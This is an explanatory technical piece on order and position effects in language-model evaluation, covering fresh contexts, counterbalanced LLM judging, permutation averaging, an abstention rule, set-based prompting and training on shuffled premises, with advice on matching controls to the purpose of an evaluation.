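Judging each item in a fresh context removes any influence from earlier items and verdicts, and it usually takes fewer tokens. Suppose the instructions take 500 tokens and each of 100 items takes 300. A single conversation would use about 1.6 million input tokens, even without the model's replies, because the whole history is resent with every request. Fresh contexts would use 80,000. Discounts for repeated text can narrow the difference in price.

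Judging each item in a fresh context does not control for order effects within an item, such as which of two essays comes first. It also removes any useful information in the conversation history. In Temkit's experiments, the models may have learned the right standard from earlier verdicts. A researcher can supply that standard by putting the same worked examples in every prompt, in a random order each time.

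Sometimes the items have to share a conversation, for example when a researcher is studying how an assistant marks a stack of essays in one sitting. The researcher can then mix strong and weak essays evenly and run several conversations with different random orders, so that each essay comes early in some and late in others. This keeps any shift in the verdicts from favoring some essays over others, but it doesn't recover the verdicts a fresh context would give. Temkit's balanced histories still shifted answers by about 10 points.

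A researcher also can't balance verdicts that the model hasn't given yet. Writing the verdicts in advance or replacing them with neutral replies solves this, but then the conversation history no longer contains the model's own verdicts.

### Swapping and averaging

Suppose a judge prefers summary X to summary Y 80% of the time when X comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If X always comes first, the researcher will report 80%. Randomizing the order removes this bias on average, but in 100 comparisons X might come first 60 times by chance, which gives 68%. Counterbalancing puts X first exactly 50 times and gives 65%.

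The 65% is a better estimate of the judge's overall preference, but each verdict is as unreliable as before. If the researcher asks once in each order, the judge picks X both times in 40% of cases, picks Y both times in 10%, and gives conflicting verdicts in the other 50%.

In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) tested a vote over all orders of the answer options. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, Gemma 2B without further training averaged 57.5% accuracy over the two orders but got only 31.0% of questions right in both. Its answer must therefore have changed with the order on 53% of questions. The vote tied on these questions, and ties were broken at random, so the procedure favored neither position but chose more than half of its answers at random. The vote scored 56.0%, where guessing would score 50%.

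Voting across option orders helps more when there are more orders. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it raised a fine-tuned Gemma 2B's score from 55.2% to 58.9%. But four options have 24 orders and five have 120, so the number of runs needed to cover them all rises quickly. Rotating the list takes fewer runs. Four rotations put each of four options in every position once, though the result can still depend on the starting order.

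Averaging over orders also can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose the question about Lena's refund leaves out the day the shop got the coat back, and the model answers "yes" 90% of the time in every order because most people return things on time. The average is also 90%, but the evidence doesn't support the answer.

### Averaging over evidence and declining to answer

*Predictable Compression Failures* proposes a rule for declining to answer in such cases. It starts from a permutation mixture, the average of a model's probabilities over several orders of the same evidence. If q₁ to qₘ are the probabilities of an outcome under m orders, the mixture gives it

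(q₁ + … + qₘ)/m.

For each of the 3,059 factual questions, the researchers put the evidence in 16 orders. They divided it into six bands and shuffled only within each band. Equal weights did almost exactly as well as weights chosen to minimize the loss.

Averaging across orders reduced the log loss by 0.104 nats for Qwen2-7B and 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B (a nat is about 1.44 bits). These gains don't show that the answers became more accurate because, according to the description of the method, the researchers scored whichever label the model gave the highest probability in the original order, even if it was wrong. For a fixed label, averaging always reduces the loss when the label's probability differs between orders, so some gain was guaranteed.

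The rule for declining compares a requirement with a budget. Write p* for the reliability the user wants and q_lo for the lowest probability that any order gave. The requirement is the KL divergence between them:

p* ln(p*/q_lo) + (1 − p*) ln((1 − p*)/(1 − q_lo)).

The budget is the average KL divergence between a trusted reference and the model's probability under each order. If the reference is certain of the outcome, this is the average of −ln q over the orders, with each term capped at 6. The system answers if the budget is at least as large as the requirement, and otherwise declines or looks for more evidence. With p* = 0.95 and a budget of 2.0 nats, it would answer if q_lo were 0.10, where the requirement is 1.99 nats, and decline if q_lo were 0.02, where the requirement is 3.52 nats.

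The researchers tested the rule on 528 held-out questions with a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and six orders. The system declined to answer 24.1% of the time, and at most 0.7% of its answers counted as hallucinations. However, only 80.5% of its answers were correct on the task itself. The researchers note that the two measures can differ, but task accuracy is closer to what a user would care about.

The rule's decisions matched the reference on 94.7% of questions with only 3 orders, 96.2% with 6 and 97.1% with 12. The researchers suggest starting with 3 orders and adding more for questions close to the threshold.

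The test is weak evidence that the rule would work in practice, because the researchers calculated the budget from the correct answers. They limit the rule to cases with an independent check, such as a database lookup or a program's unit tests, but such a check can often settle the question without the rule.

The formula also seems to be backwards, because −ln q grows as the model's probability for the right answer falls. If that probability were only 0.10 in every order, the budget would be 2.30 nats, more than the required 1.99, and the system would answer. An appendix lists budgets that rise with the model's probability, which this formula can't produce, so the published results may come from a different calculation.

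In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) aim to separate uncertainty that more data would remove from randomness that would remain, like that of a fair coin. Their method assumes that the model treats its examples as exchangeable, so they shuffle the examples in the prompt and average the predictions across orders. Averaging doesn't ensure the martingale property, which they encourage separately by using only invented examples that leave the average prediction almost unchanged.

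Averaging a model's predictions across orders can make an order effect look like ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% under one order and 10% under another. Each prediction has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.47 bits, while their average, 50%, has an entropy of 1 bit. The extra 0.53 bits come from the order effect, but the average is the same as for a model that gave 50% both times.

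### Removing order inside the model

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, introduced set-based prompting, which removes the order of chosen pieces of text without retraining the model. Suppose a question fills positions 1 to 6 and several answer options follow. Set-based prompting makes two changes:

- Every option starts at position 7, so the position encodings no longer show which came first.
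- A modified mask stops the tokens in one option from drawing on the tokens in another.

Tokens after the options can still attend to all of them. Attention sums the contributions from each token, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so the output is the same for every order of the options.

The modified mask also stops the model from mixing up the contents of the options. Egressy and Stühmer explain that when pieces of text share positions but their tokens can all attend to each other, the model can't distinguish a text that calls Paris great and London awful from one that says the reverse, because the same words occupy the same positions.

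Set-based prompting can reduce accuracy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared it on MMLU with ordinary prompts in all 24 orders of the options. For the Llama 2 models, its accuracy was within or above the middle half of the 24 results, but for Llama 3 it was as low as with the worst order. They suggest that accuracy falls because the model does less computation, can't use one option when encoding another, and receives input unlike anything in its training. Numbering the options raised accuracy but reintroduced an order, so the method no longer guaranteed that the order of the options wouldn't affect the output.

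The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an API. Even with that access, rounding can make the answers depend on order again. Egressy and Stühmer had to run their order-invariant models at higher numerical precision to get identical answers.

Later work recovered the lost accuracy through training. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the set-based format. Training that only raised the probability of the right answer made accuracy worse. Accuracy improved when they also required a gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. With r and w for the average log probability per token of these two answers, and m for the required gap, the loss is

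max(0, m − (r − w)).

On CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data, the trained models got more questions right than the original models, even when the original models were given credit for a right answer in either of two orders. Practice with multiple-choice questions may explain part of this gain, but training on the same questions in the ordinary format helped less.

Egressy and Stühmer combined similar changes with a mask that lets tokens in the prompt draw on later ones, and trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the options came in random order, the new design beat the ordinary one in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set. In 16 of the 20, a single run of the new design also beat a vote over as many as 24 orders. All the questions were multiple choice, so we can't tell how well the design would work for long documents or open-ended answers.

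### Training on shuffled premises and divided tasks

Training can also make a model cope better with different orders without changing its architecture. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, trained three models on about 1,000 problems from each of three logic collections, with or without an extra copy of each problem that had its premises shuffled. These are the average accuracies:

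| Model | Shuffled copies in training | Original order | Shuffled order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 62.9% | 61.8% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 70.7% | 69.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 54.9% | 52.9% | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 63.1% | 62.6% | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 44.2% | 44.5% | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 58.7% | 58.4% | 0.3 |

The shuffled copies raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points in both orders, but the average gap between orders fell only from 0.95 to 0.82 points. The gap was already small, so it had little room to shrink. He et al. don't report how often individual answers changed, so the effect on consistency is unknown.

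On one collection of problems, accuracy peaked with three or four shuffled copies per problem and fell with five. He et al. also shuffled the steps of worked solutions. On one test with shuffled premises, Llama 3's accuracy was 76.8% when every step still came after the steps it relied on, and 69.2% when the shuffling ignored those dependencies.

In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to keep notes instead of the full history during tasks spread over several turns. At each turn, the model received the question, one new piece of information and its notes so far, then rewrote the notes in at most 256 tokens. At the end, it answered from the question and the notes alone. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

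The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 37.0% to 87.7% on problems from GSM8K and from 26.0% to 63.8% on MATH500, a harder set that was not in its training. Some of this gain probably came from learning to use notes at all, so Luo and colleagues also trained models with the full history. When all the models received the full history in the test, those trained with notes scored 15 to 36 points higher.

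These tasks were easier in one respect than those of Laban and colleagues, because every turn included the question, much like the reminders in SNOWBALL. Irrelevant text also still reduced accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.8% on MATH500 with four unrelated passages between turns, while a version trained with such passages scored 57.0%.

All these methods change the model or how it is run. That is useful to a developer, but a researcher who wants to know how an existing product behaves has to test the version people use.

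### When the model should still use order

A model that always ignored order would fail when order carries information. After fine-tuning, Oh and Gobet's models ignored the order of independent similarity judgments but used the order of offers that depended on earlier answers. They learned this from the data, without a constraint on their architecture. Set-based prompting would have hidden the order of the offers as well as the irrelevant order of the similarity judgments. Oh and Gobet could find only one experiment suitable for the independent case, because trials depend on earlier ones in most of the 160 experiments in their data.

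Chlon and colleagues state that an average over prompt orders should leave out any order that changes the right answer or the meaning of the task. If a full shuffle would change either one, a researcher can often shuffle part of the prompt instead. In a criminal case, for example, the witness statements could come in random order while the events within each statement stay in sequence. If a search engine ranked the documents, shuffling them only within bands of similar rank keeps most of the information in the ranking.

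### Choosing controls by purpose

A benchmark score is usually meant to compare models fairly at a reasonable cost. The right answer should appear equally often in each position. If a model always picks A when guessing, and A is right in 40% of four-option questions, it will get 40% of its guesses right instead of 25%. With one run per question, the researcher can randomize the order of the options in each question and use the same orders for every model. Running each question in all four rotations of its options gives a more precise average and shows how often answers change.

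The right procedure for a batch of LLM judgments depends on whether anyone will use the individual verdicts. If the goal is to find which of two systems wins more often, the researcher can judge each pair in both orders, each time in a fresh context, and give each system half a win when the two verdicts conflict. If each verdict matters, as when choosing training examples, the researcher has to resolve each conflict with more calls or a human decision. Judging 1,000 pairs in both orders takes 2,000 calls, and a 30% conflict rate leaves 300 pairs to resolve. Swapping the order won't remove a preference for longer texts, which needs a separate control.

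A survey of a model's stated values has no correct answers to check against, so consistency is especially important. The researcher can ask each question in a fresh context, using two orders of the options, two ways of lettering them and two directions of wording, which makes eight versions. An average of 50% agreement could mean that the model is evenly split in every version, or that it always agrees in four versions and always disagrees in the other four. In the second case, the model has no stable view on the question. If users are likely to ask several such questions in a row, a second survey can put the questions in one conversation in random orders. Its results belong in a separate report, because they include the influence of the model's earlier answers.

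An evaluation of a product used in long conversations should keep the conversation history, because the history's effect is part of what is being measured. The test conversations should be as long as real ones and include the model's own replies, along with any summaries or notes the product normally uses. A fresh context is still useful for comparison. For example, if an assistant gives safe advice about a medicine 98% of the time in a fresh context and 90% after 50 turns, then 90% is the rate users get at that point, and the 8-point difference is the effect of the conversation. Replacing parts of the history with neutral replies or filler can then help find the cause, but the product's score should come from the unedited conversations.
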